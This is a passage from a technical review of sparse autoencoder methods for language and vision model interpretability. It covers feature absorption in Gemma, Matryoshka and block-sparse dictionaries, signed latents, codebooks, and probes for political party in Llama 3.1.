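Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained plain L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions and varied how many of the features formed nested pairs. In 200 runs, no SAE recovered all the features and no latent met the criterion for merging a pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no merges and no full recoveries, although a third of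 those dictionaries were too small to recover every feature.

This is weak evidence against absorption in language models. A nested child appeared in only one in 1,024 samples and one in 32 of its parent's appearances, so a merged latent would have saved very little. But the result shows that a calculation about the objective cannot predict what every SAE will learn.

### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a token, a variable whose values are known. For tokens made of English letters, it takes exactly one of 26 values. Each value is also a parent, whose children are the tokens that start with that letter. These children exclude each other because a token cannot be both "short" and "snake". A dictionary with a latent for every token would need no letter latents. But Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens, and the SAEs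 in the study had roughly 16,000 or 65,000 latents, so only some tokens could have their own latent.

The researchers gave Gemma prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. For each letter, they then found the Gemma Scope SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to that letter's probe.

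No SAE matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in sparser SAEs, and the reverse in denser ones. F1 scores were highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best level of sparsity also differed among the 26 letters.

In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it fails to activate on "short". Latent 1085 activates on "short" and its variants instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

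Setting latent 1085, the "short" latent, to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relied on the S component within this latent.

We would expect a cosine as low as 0.12 when the child component is much stronger than the parent component. If the two are at right angles, the child component is about eight times as long. Under an L1 penalty, absorption then avoids 94% of the penalty that a separate parent latent would add, compared with 59% when the components are equally long. Under an L0 penalty, which Gemma Scope uses, absorption removes one active latent regardless of the lengths. A weak parent component is therefore at least as worthwhile to absorb as a strong one, and its absorption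 is harder to notice.

#### Counting splits and absorptions

To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues used *k-sparse probing*, which trains a probe on only the $k$ most useful latents. They counted a feature as split if adding one more latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE at layer 0, adding a second latent raised the score for "starts with L" by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. One of the first two latents responded to a lowercase "l" and the other to a capital "L". The score for "starts with N" hardly changed after the first latent. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

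The absorption metric builds on this:

1. Find all the latents into which a letter has split.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of them are silent although the probe recognises the letter.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

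The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. It does not count splits with latents that k-sparse probing can find. It also excludes tokens on which the letter latent is merely weak, or on which several latents share the absorbed direction, so it probably underestimates absorption. The metric works only up to layer 17 in Gemma, because by later layers the model has already moved the letter information to the position where it answers.

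Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with the dictionary's sparsity and width, although widening a dictionary also reduces hedging. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 on layer 12 of the same Gemma model, for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active on average.

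Absorption also seems to limit steering. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma reported by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on another. The edits worked better with the narrower SAEs, but the averages hid large differences between words, with the edits working completely on some and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off latent 6510 has no effect on a word for which it was already inactive.

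*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proposes a graded measure of how much of a latent has been lost, which a single rate does not show. The measure compares two dictionaries by distributing the energy (mean squared activity) of each latent in one among the latents in the other, favouring those active on the same tokens. In the paper's idealised model of a split, the broad latent's energy divides among its pieces. In its model of absorption, the share of the general latent's energy that moves to the specific latent equals the share that the specific latent absorbed.

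This avoids a problem with searching for the single best match. If a latent splits into three pieces of equal energy, its activity has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, and a search with a strict threshold would wrongly count the feature as missing. However, the method needs a second dictionary in which the parent latent is intact, and in full dictionaries unrelated latents also compete for the energy.

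### Matryoshka SAEs

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is the best-tested remedy. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation on their own. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of prefix lengths, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

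Their SAEs for Gemma had 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose "animal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "dog" is not. On a dog token, the smallest dictionary can represent $a$ but not $d$. The squared error is 1 if the "animal" latent is active and 2 if absorption has turned it off. Every prefix that contains "animal" but not "dog" has this extra error, which can outweigh the benefit of using one fewer latent.

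This protection against absorption depends on the order of the latents. If the parent and child latents both fall between the same two prefix lengths, no prefix contains one without the other, and absorption improves the training objective as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. A very common child could therefore still absorb its parent if both are among the first 2,048 latents.

Bussmann and colleagues first examined a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to Lily or Sue, which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general latent for female words still responded to both.

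The benchmark on Gemma gave a large difference as well:

| Layer 12, 40 active latents on average | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. On most of the other tests, they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse.

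The cost is hedging. Each prefix is itself a narrow SAE, and Chanin and colleagues showed that narrow SAEs mix correlated features. With "animal" in the smallest dictionary and three equally common, exhaustive children outside it, the direction that minimises the squared error is the average of all animal activations:

$$a+\tfrac13(d+c+f).$$

This direction has a cosine of 0.87 with $a$. If the children are rare compared with their parent, the shift away from $a$ is small. To reconstruct a dog exactly, the larger dictionary must add $\tfrac23d-\tfrac13c-\tfrac13f$ to this direction. The added vector points from the centre of the triangle with corners $d$, $c$ and $f$ to the corner $d$. For an exclusive variable, the parent and child latents are therefore the mean and the centred value vectors, the same description used in the case for whole variables. Someone who wants one clean direction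 per feature would call both latents contaminated.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee that dictionaries will learn the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Synthetic trees with exclusive siblings

There is no list of a language model's true features to check these results against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is. In the standard benchmark, all siblings are mutually exclusive, so if several would be active, the program picks one at random and switches off the rest. A parent can be active without any of its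 children, so the children are not exhaustive. Because these rules make features active less often, the program raises their original probabilities of being active to compensate. About 34 features are active at a time.

They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents, fewer than there were features, because they assume that SAEs for language models are always too narrow. They then matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's activity detected that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.974 for linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but had poor F1 scores.

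The comparison with probes is not quite even. The probes had an advantage because each had its own tuned threshold, whereas a latent counted as active at any value above zero. The SAEs also had an advantage, since features that no latent matched did not lower their score. The result still shows that SAEs can fall short even when every feature is a single direction, so curved or otherwise complicated features cannot be the only cause of their errors.

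The benchmark does not show what exclusivity contributes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of superposition, the strength and form of the correlations, the frequencies and sizes of the features, and the depth of the trees. Matryoshka SAEs generally still led in latent quality. But no reported experiment removes exclusivity while keeping everything else fixed. The test with deeper trees also reduces the number of children from four to two, so it does not vary depth alone.

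Their software can run the missing experiment because it sets exclusivity separately for each parent. Based on the earlier calculation, exclusive children should absorb more of their parent than equally frequent children that can occur together, because only children that occur together would add the parent direction twice.

### Finer descriptions and false negatives

*C²R* (2026) places splitting and absorption on a single scale, based on how much of a feature's direction a second latent carries. This fits their shared cause, but they have different consequences for someone interpreting the latents.

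A complete split can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues do not consider separate latents for "l" and "L" a problem, since both are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful. If "dog", "cat" and "fish" cover every animal, a reader can recover "animal" by checking whether any of the three is active. For a categorical variable, the finer latents may even be the values the reader wanted. Bussmann and colleagues object that the model may use the general concept, which no latent now represents. This does make it harder to trace how the model works, but the information is still present and the labels of the narrow latents are correct.

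Absorption makes a latent's label wrong in a way that the usual examples don't reveal. Researchers usually interpret a latent from a dashboard of the texts on which it is most active. For the "animal" latent with 10% recall, every example would show an animal. The dashboard selects examples by the latent's activity, so the dogs that the latent misses cannot appear, however many examples it shows. Finding them requires labels or a probe to identify tokens on which the latent should be active.

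Co-occurrence does not reveal the gap either. One test for a parent latent is whether it is active whenever some other latent is. *Tree SAE* (2026) finds this test necessary but not sufficient, because very common latents pass it as parents of many unrelated ones. In an ordinary SAE, absorption also causes the opposite error, where a true parent fails the test because absorption has removed its overlap with the child.

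The decoder can partly compensate for absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the absorbed parent latent still had the correct decoder direction, and only its encoder had a gap. We can therefore measure the whole reconstruction's component along that direction, whether or not the parent latent is active. For a dog, the merged latent contributes $\sqrt2\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}=1$, exactly what an active "animal" latent would have contributed. Chanin and colleagues suggest a similar sum along a probe's direction so that their metric would also work in late layers. In a full dictionary, unrelated latents add interference to this measurement, so we still need some labelled examples to choose the value above which a feature counts as present.

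## Dictionaries with groups, signs or exclusive choices built in

Matryoshka SAEs change how a dictionary is trained, but each latent still has one direction and a non-negative activation. Other designs replace this unit with a group of directions, a direction whose activation can be positive or negative, or a choice from a list. Each design suits a different kind of variable, and only the choice from a list has anything like a set of mutually exclusive values.

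### Covering a subspace with single directions

The argument for groups starts from features that vary continuously over a plane or a larger subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider one feature that can point anywhere in a subspace of $d$ dimensions, at a fixed distance $t$ from zero. Its possible values form a sphere. Suppose a dictionary has to approximate every point on the sphere to within an error $\varepsilon$, with at most $k$ active latents at a time. They prove that for $k<d$ the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

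$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent the exponent is $d-1$. Making the error ten times smaller then multiplies the bound by 10 in two dimensions, by 100 in three and by a million in seven.

Covering a circle to within 10% of its radius takes exactly 16 lines through the centre, because each line covers about 11.5 degrees at either end. The theorem allows negative latents, but an ordinary SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs 32 directions, two for each line.

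Once $k$ reaches $d$, the bound disappears, because $d$ directions at right angles can reconstruct every point. An SAE with 60 active latents has enough to do this for many features, so the theorem explains splitting only if something keeps the number of active latents per feature low. The L1 penalty keeps it low for the same reason that, as Dorrell found, it favours latents for combinations of variables when width is unlimited.

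Dalili and Mahdavi conclude that the objective drives any trained dictionary into the exponential regime, which is more than they prove. Their proof starts from a correct set of $d$ directions plus a spare latent that is inactive on part of the sphere, and rotates the spare latent towards that part. The loss stays flat until the spare latent becomes active there, then falls. So the correct set is not a global minimum, but gradient descent may get no signal to leave it.

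The covering theorem does not apply to categorical variables with sharp values, because it requires the feature to fill at least a patch of the sphere. Twelve unordered values span eleven dimensions, but twelve latents reconstruct them exactly however small $\varepsilon$ is. The factor multiplying $C$ would be $10^{10}$ at a 10% error if the feature filled the whole sphere in those eleven dimensions. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect SAEs to split continuous features such as colour or temperature, but it gives no reason to expect trouble with categorical ones such as dog breed.

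### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware SAE (SASA), divides the latents into groups of $r$. For each group $g$, the encoder computes $r$ signed numbers, $p_g = E_g x$. SASA keeps the $s$ groups whose vectors $p_g$ are longest, sets the others to zero, and adds up the contributions $D_g\,p_g$ of the groups that remain. Using one coordinate of an active group costs as much as using all of them. The training loss is

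$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_g \lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It charges each group for every dimension it uses, so a group of six that holds a two-dimensional feature should let its other four dimensions shrink to zero.

They prove that this reverses the result for L1. If a feature is spread evenly over its sphere, the groups are large enough, one group is active at a time and $\lambda$ is small, then every global minimum puts the feature in a single group that spans exactly the feature's subspace. Any group that represents part of the sphere still needs all $d$ dimensions, so splitting the feature between two groups would mean applying the penalty twice.

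That reason also fails for sharp values. Suppose $K$ equally common values have directions at right angles, each of length one. A group that handles a single value needs one dimension, so $K$ such groups are penalised for $K$ dimensions, as is one group that handles all the values. Each dimension has the same average squared activity either way, so the reconstruction errors also match and the losses are identical. If three values instead form a triangle around zero, one group is penalised for two dimensions and three groups for three, so a weak penalty favours using one group. SASA's loss can therefore favour a single group for a centred simplex, but not for the values of a variable that is usually absent, because their directions can stay at right angles.

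For GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with existing SAEs that had seen twice as much text:

| | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, SAE | Mistral, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300M | 150M | 1B | 500M |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Sparsity (L0) | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Mean first-letter absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

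Other people trained the baselines, so differences in training, as well as design, could explain the results. A second comparison is fairer because all six designs were trained on the same GPT-2 activations for the same time. SASA still had the lowest mean absorption, though its advantage was smaller than the table suggests. Its mean was 4.6%, against 11.4% for TopK, the next best, and 55.3% for JumpReLU. SASA and TopK scored about the same on automated interpretability.

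The theoretical argument that SASA needs less text holds only for higher-dimensional features. For a circle in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with a 10% error and 95% confidence, SASA's guarantee requires roughly 530,000 activations, whereas the corresponding lower limit for a dictionary of 16 directions is under a hundred.

Their main example is Group 1473 in GPT-2, whose six directions respond to days, months, seasons and years. Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years contained 35 latents in total. Within Group 1473, each kind of time word occupies a separate region, and the seasons appear in order. But the group combines several variables. When it is active, the token probably concerns time, but a reader still has to use the position within the group to tell whether the token is a day or a month, and then which one.

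### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to vision models in *Structuring Sparsity*. They call the groups "blocks" and the dictionaries "block-sparse featurizers", and they assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. They build three versions. The "vanilla" version learns a free encoder and keeps the $k$ longest blocks. The Grassmannian version makes the directions in each block orthogonal and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The Group Lasso version shrinks the length of every block and drops those that reach zero.

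On artificial data made by summing lines, circles, spheres and other known shapes, the best block for each shape reconstructed 93% to 97% of its variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Some of this gap arises because the SAE was scored on single units, and no single direction can reconstruct a circle.

Fel and colleagues asked which dictionary describes the activations of the image model DINOv3 in the fewest bits. Grouping directions into blocks reduces the bits needed to identify the active units. Identifying 12 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 110 bits, while identifying 4 active blocks out of 1,000, each with three directions, takes about 35. But blocks also require extra bits to specify the position inside each active block. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. When the researchers allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used only about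 three on average.

I would not assume this result holds for unordered variables. In a one-hot code, the index of the active latent gives the value, and specifying one of three values takes only about 1.6 bits. A block's coordinates take more bits to encode, unless the coding scheme uses the fact that only three positions occur. Blocks may suit DINOv3's concepts because those concepts vary by degrees. Curve orientation, Fel and colleagues' clearest example, also varies by degrees. In the older image model InceptionV1, a single block covers every orientation of a curve, while each neuron or SAE latent covers a narrow range.

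#### Split and merged blocks

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used a harder version of the artificial test, with 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. Four features were present at a time, and the Grassmannian featurizer had 256 blocks of three dimensions. Its average recovery was 0.77, against 0.36 for an SAE. Regrouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. When the features were correlated, the regrouped SAE scored only 0.59, while the block featurizer's score did not change. Learning the groups during training therefore worked better than finding them afterwards, but the advantage was smaller than the gap between 0.77 and 0.36.

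Many features were still split between two blocks, usually at nearly right angles to each other. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked such pairs and found that both blocks begin to represent the feature early in training and then drift apart, though they don't fully understand why. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, prevents two blocks with overlapping directions from activating on the same sample and eventually assigns the feature to whichever block wins more often. It raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

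Because every block had three dimensions, some blocks also merged up to three unrelated linear features. The researchers tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions in four different training schemes. All four failed because a feature that settles early in a block of the wrong size cannot move without raising the loss. This is a problem for categorical variables, which vary in size.

#### Guidance from labels

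Labels can help decide what goes in a block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of 75 kinds of object in photographs to choose the starting directions of blocks in a DINOv3 dictionary, then rewarded blocks for reconstructing and locating those objects. With 75 blocks, a single block for each kind of object detected 90.6% of the image crops containing it, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. For kinds of object left out of the guidance, the detection rate was 66.1%, compared with 57.2% for an unguided featurizer.

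In a larger version with 4,096 blocks, a single block reconstructed 42.8% of the difference between an object and its background, twice the unguided share. The share of variance explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. Each of the 75 guided blocks stands for only one value of the variable "kind of object", and nothing in the dictionary connects these blocks.

### Values inside a block

Suppose a two-dimensional block holds exactly the attitude that a model attributes to a writer, and its activations form three clusters, for "supports", "opposes" and "neutral". The dictionary contains two directions for this block but doesn't list the clusters. The directions need not point at any cluster, since rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor which blocks are active. Fel and colleagues therefore ignore the learned axes and plot a block's contributions along their principal components. If the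 three values are equally common and lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the principal components are also arbitrary, because the variance is the same in every direction.

Researchers still have to find the clusters within each block after training. This is much easier than grouping latents across a whole dictionary, and it can reveal blocks that have merged several features. For example, three independent yes-or-no features in one block produce eight clusters, at the corners of a box, while a variable with four values produces four. But the training loss doesn't reward a block for having clusters or discourage a reconstruction halfway between two of them. The default problem also remains, because a block switches off on any value that lies at zero.

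Like neighbor distance minimization, a SASA block gives a variable's subspace but does not identify the variable's values. Dalili and Mahdavi list this among SASA's limitations and say they often rely on manual inspection to interpret groups.

### Signed latents

A smaller change to the SAE is to let latents be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* assumes that many features are opposite ends of one line, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The SAE measures how far an activation lies along a latent's direction. If the result falls within a learned range around zero, the latent is zero. Otherwise, the latent takes a positive or negative value, which adds or subtracts the same decoder direction.

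If a fraction $p$ of all features come in exact opposite pairs, a dictionary of $H$ latents can shrink to $H(1-p/2)$. Each signed latent needs three extra parameters besides its $n$-dimensional direction. The total falls if

$$\left(1-\tfrac p2\right)(n+3) < n, \qquad\text{that is, if } p > \frac{6}{n+3}.$$

For activations with 2,048 dimensions this is about 0.3%, so the saving on paper begins almost immediately.

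The experiments compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 non-negative ones at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 active latents, the explained variance differed by between $-0.008$ and $+0.022$, and the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed version. These results do not establish that signed latents have twice the capacity, because many of the wider baseline's latents were dead. At one of the six sites, 73% were dead at a similar sparsity, leaving fewer than 9,000 in use. At equal width, the signed version reconstructed better at two sites and about equally or slightly worse at four.

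The most important finding for someone looking for two-valued variables is that judges who did not know which method had produced a latent could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a signed latent. The same was true of nearly opposite pairs of latents in the ordinary SAEs. Depending on the site and width, between 4% and 77% of signed latents were usable in both directions, but most of these seem to pack two unrelated things along one line. Pushing a signed latent up and down moved the model's output in opposite ways, which pairs of non-negative latents did not do. Signed latents are therefore convenient for controlling the output, though they do not necessarily have a meaning.

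Signed latents suit variables with two values because two centred values always lie on a line through their mean. They also suit an ordered set of three, with "neutral" at zero between "opposes" and "supports". Three equally distant values form a triangle, so they can't all be opposite to each other. Two signed latents can still span the plane of the triangle. If the first latent points at one corner, that corner has the code $(1,0)$ and the others have $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The sign of the first latent separates one value from the other two, so the code is compact but no longer one-hot. Its average L1 penalty is 1.24, against 1 for three non-negative latents, so the penalty favours three latents even in a signed dictionary. If the values are at right angles, as they can be for a variable that is often absent, no two of them can share a latent.

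### One choice from a codebook

Unlike groups and signs, vector quantization makes dictionary entries mutually exclusive. It replaces each activation with the nearest vector from a list, called a *codebook*, so exactly one entry is active. This assumes that a single categorical variable can describe everything an activation represents.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin (2023) relaxed this by using a sum of a few codebook entries, or codes, at each layer. The language model was fine-tuned to work with these sums and lost only a little performance. One test used sequences from a finite state machine, which is in exactly one state at a time. The machine had far more states than the network had neurons. Activating the codes associated with a behaviour made the model produce it. Because the method changes the network, the codes describe the altered model, and an auditor of the original could not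 rely on them.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, a codebook and a decoder on a model's final-layer activations, without changing the model, and assigned each token to one codebook entry. They tested the entries on news articles with four topic labels, on positive and negative film reviews, and on toxic and harmless comments. They removed the average vector of the assigned entry from the activation and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On a Qwen model, the change was 0.44 for news and 0.30 for both reviews and comments. When they instead grouped tokens by their most active SAE latent, the change was 0.34 for news, 0.06 for reviews and 0.09 for comments.

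This comparison is unfavorable to the SAE because keeping one latent per token discards most of its code. An average over many activations also includes whatever they all have in common, so removing it may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the topic. K-means, a standard clustering method, performed nearly as well as the codebook in several of the other tests. The codebook's entries are also much more specific than the labels. About 400 entries covered four news topics, with separate ones for baseball players and football clubs.

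#### Why one codebook is not enough

A single codebook allows only one entry to be active at a time. Entries for "opposes", "formal text" and "about taxes" therefore can't be active together, even though all three can apply to the same passage. To represent every case exactly, the codebook needs an entry for each combination. For an Othello board, that means $3^{64}$ entries, or about $3.4\times10^{30}$, including positions the rules forbid. If each square has its own three-entry codebook, 192 entries are enough.

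Fel and colleagues measured the error caused by such a single choice in MFA, a recent method that assigns each activation to one of several subspaces, or to a weighted average of them when the assignment is uncertain. On their sums of known shapes, MFA recovered only 38% of the variance. Adding the contributions of the same learned subspaces instead of averaging them raised this to 88%, so the subspaces were mostly right but the assumption of a single choice was wrong.

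Categorical structure calls for one choice per variable. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), a paper on energy-efficient codes, describes an autoencoder that makes such choices and traces it to work from 2017. Its code has $N$ groups of $K$ entries, and exactly one entry in each group is active. During training, the encoder turns the scores in each group into probabilities with random noise added (a Gumbel-softmax), so that gradients can pass through the choice. With $N=64$ and $K=3$, this is the one-hot code of an Othello board.

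This design would fit a language model less well, because every group must have the same number of entries and make a choice on every token. A variable that is usually absent would need an entry for "none", which would be chosen nearly always. But training includes a penalty that pushes the entries of a group towards equal use, which would work against any rare value or common default. These choices could be changed. Letting groups vary in size and switch off, for example, would combine the gate of a block with the exclusive choice of a codebook. A method's name is a poor guide to whether its entries exclude each other. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) uses an "exclusive sparsity" penalty that makes regions of an image compete for the same latent.

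### What an encoder can separate

Even an ordinary SAE's encoder builds in assumptions about the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe these assumptions by the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a value only if such a boundary separates it from the other values. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents active, which gives them more flexible regions bounded by angles, but fixing $k$ assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

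The corners of a simplex satisfy the first assumption, since a flat boundary can separate any corner from the others. Values on a line may not satisfy it: if "neutral" is halfway between "supports" and "opposes", every half-space that contains "neutral" also contains at least one of the other two, so no ReLU latent can be active on "neutral" alone.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an encoder without these limits. It compares the activation with a set of learned prototypes and converts the distances into weights that are never negative and sum to one, most of them exactly zero. An activation close to one prototype gets a one-hot code, and an activation between several gets a mixture. On two-dimensional clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents never exceeded an F1 score of 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, while SpaDE reached 1.

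The weights are a natural way to represent one categorical variable, including a model's uncertainty over its values. However, SpaDE uses a single set of weights for the whole dictionary, so the weight on a latent for "opposes" has to fall whenever a latent for another variable becomes active. SpaDE therefore has a milder form of the codebook's problem.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents the matching-pursuit SAE, which also changes the encoder and assumes a hierarchy. At each step, it picks the latent best aligned with the part of the activation not yet explained. For a dog, with activation $a+d$, it can first select "animal" and then "dog". The paper tests it on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents have three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE avoided that but gave siblings negative components of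 each other. Matching pursuit recovered both levels, unless siblings had very similar directions.

The step-by-step search does not by itself rule out absorption. If the dictionary contained a merged latent along $a+d$, its match with the activation would be $\sqrt2$, compared with 1 for either separate latent, so the encoder would select it first. This may partly explain the design's poor F1 scores on the larger trees of SynthSAEBench.

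The paper warns that the design may fit badly "in settings with categorical structure". One possible reason is that the encoder can select two siblings on the same token. If an activation is mostly "dog" with a small stray component along "cat", the encoder can use a spare step to select "cat" as well.

### Tests with labelled categories

Hindupur and colleagues come closest to testing a design on labelled categorical variables, and they say they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts. They trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, where each token has one part of speech, and SpaDE had a latent with an F1 score of 1 for every part of speech. On DINOv2 activations for images from ten classes, it had a perfect latent for four of the classes. The other designs scored lower and had more latents that were active across categories. Each experiment had only one labelled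 variable, which is the case that best suits a single set of competing weights, so the results don't show what would happen with several variables at once.

The remaining tests treat every value as a separate target. The first-letter absorption score that Dalili and Mahdavi report checks one letter at a time, so it would not show whether one group held the whole alphabet. Fel and colleagues looked for the best block for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, and found that blocks detected classes better than single latents did. Yu and colleagues used the four news topics to measure an effect on the model's answers, and did not test whether the codebook recovered the topics.

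A categorical variable has the structure of several exclusive choices made side by side, and dictionaries with this structure have the least evidence for or against them. A board-game model would be a good place to test one. One could train a dictionary with 64 three-way choices on OthelloGPT's activations and check against the true board whether each choice corresponds to a square and its entries to *empty*, *mine* and *yours*. They might not, because the late layers also contain patterns across squares, and a choice could just as well represent one of those.

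## Stance, attributes and the needs of an audit

A dictionary that only has to supply leads for other methods to check may not have to represent every value of a variable, or the variable as a whole. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They distinguish acting on a concept chosen in advance, such as detecting mentions of dogs, from discovering concepts that nobody had specified. In their reading, SAEs have disappointed at the first task and done well at the second.

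Part of the evidence Peng, Movva and colleagues cite is a study in which Movva and colleagues looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on a model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was already active just after the first line, which ended in "grab it", and interventions confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme.

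An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection, because once researchers have identified what to look for, they can label data for it directly and stop using the latent. Suppose a latent for "opposes" misses half of all opposition. An auditor could still learn from it that the model may track a writer's attitude, and could then collect examples of support, opposition and neutrality. It would then matter much less whether the dictionary represents values or whole variables.

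But later checks can only reject leads, so they cannot recover a default value, which has no latent and never becomes a lead. Discovery can also depend on having a latent for a specific value. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that a latent for all animals could not have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit". They accept that SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important. Audits involve both discovery, such as looking for a hidden behaviour, and detection, such as checking which attitude a model attributes to a writer.

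### Party and stance in Llama 3.1

A politician's party is easier to label than an attitude. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party, to study Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Linear probes for party did little better than chance in the first layers, then improved until about layer 14. At layer 18, the probe had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.935. When Tam asked the model for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time.

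The difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activation gave a much worse direction than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.715. The probe also uses a single direction, but it can do better by discounting directions in which tweets vary for other reasons. The gap is therefore not enough to support Tam's view that the model represents party in several dimensions.

Tam then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the tweets' activations. With an L1 penalty, an average of more than 27,000 latents were active per activation. Such a code is useless for finding rival values, because nearly every latent is active alongside nearly every other. Tam switched to a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. At layer 18, a probe on its code reached an AUROC of 0.911, so the code kept most of the information about party. But the training set was small. Tam seems to have used one activation per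 tweet, or fewer than six per latent.

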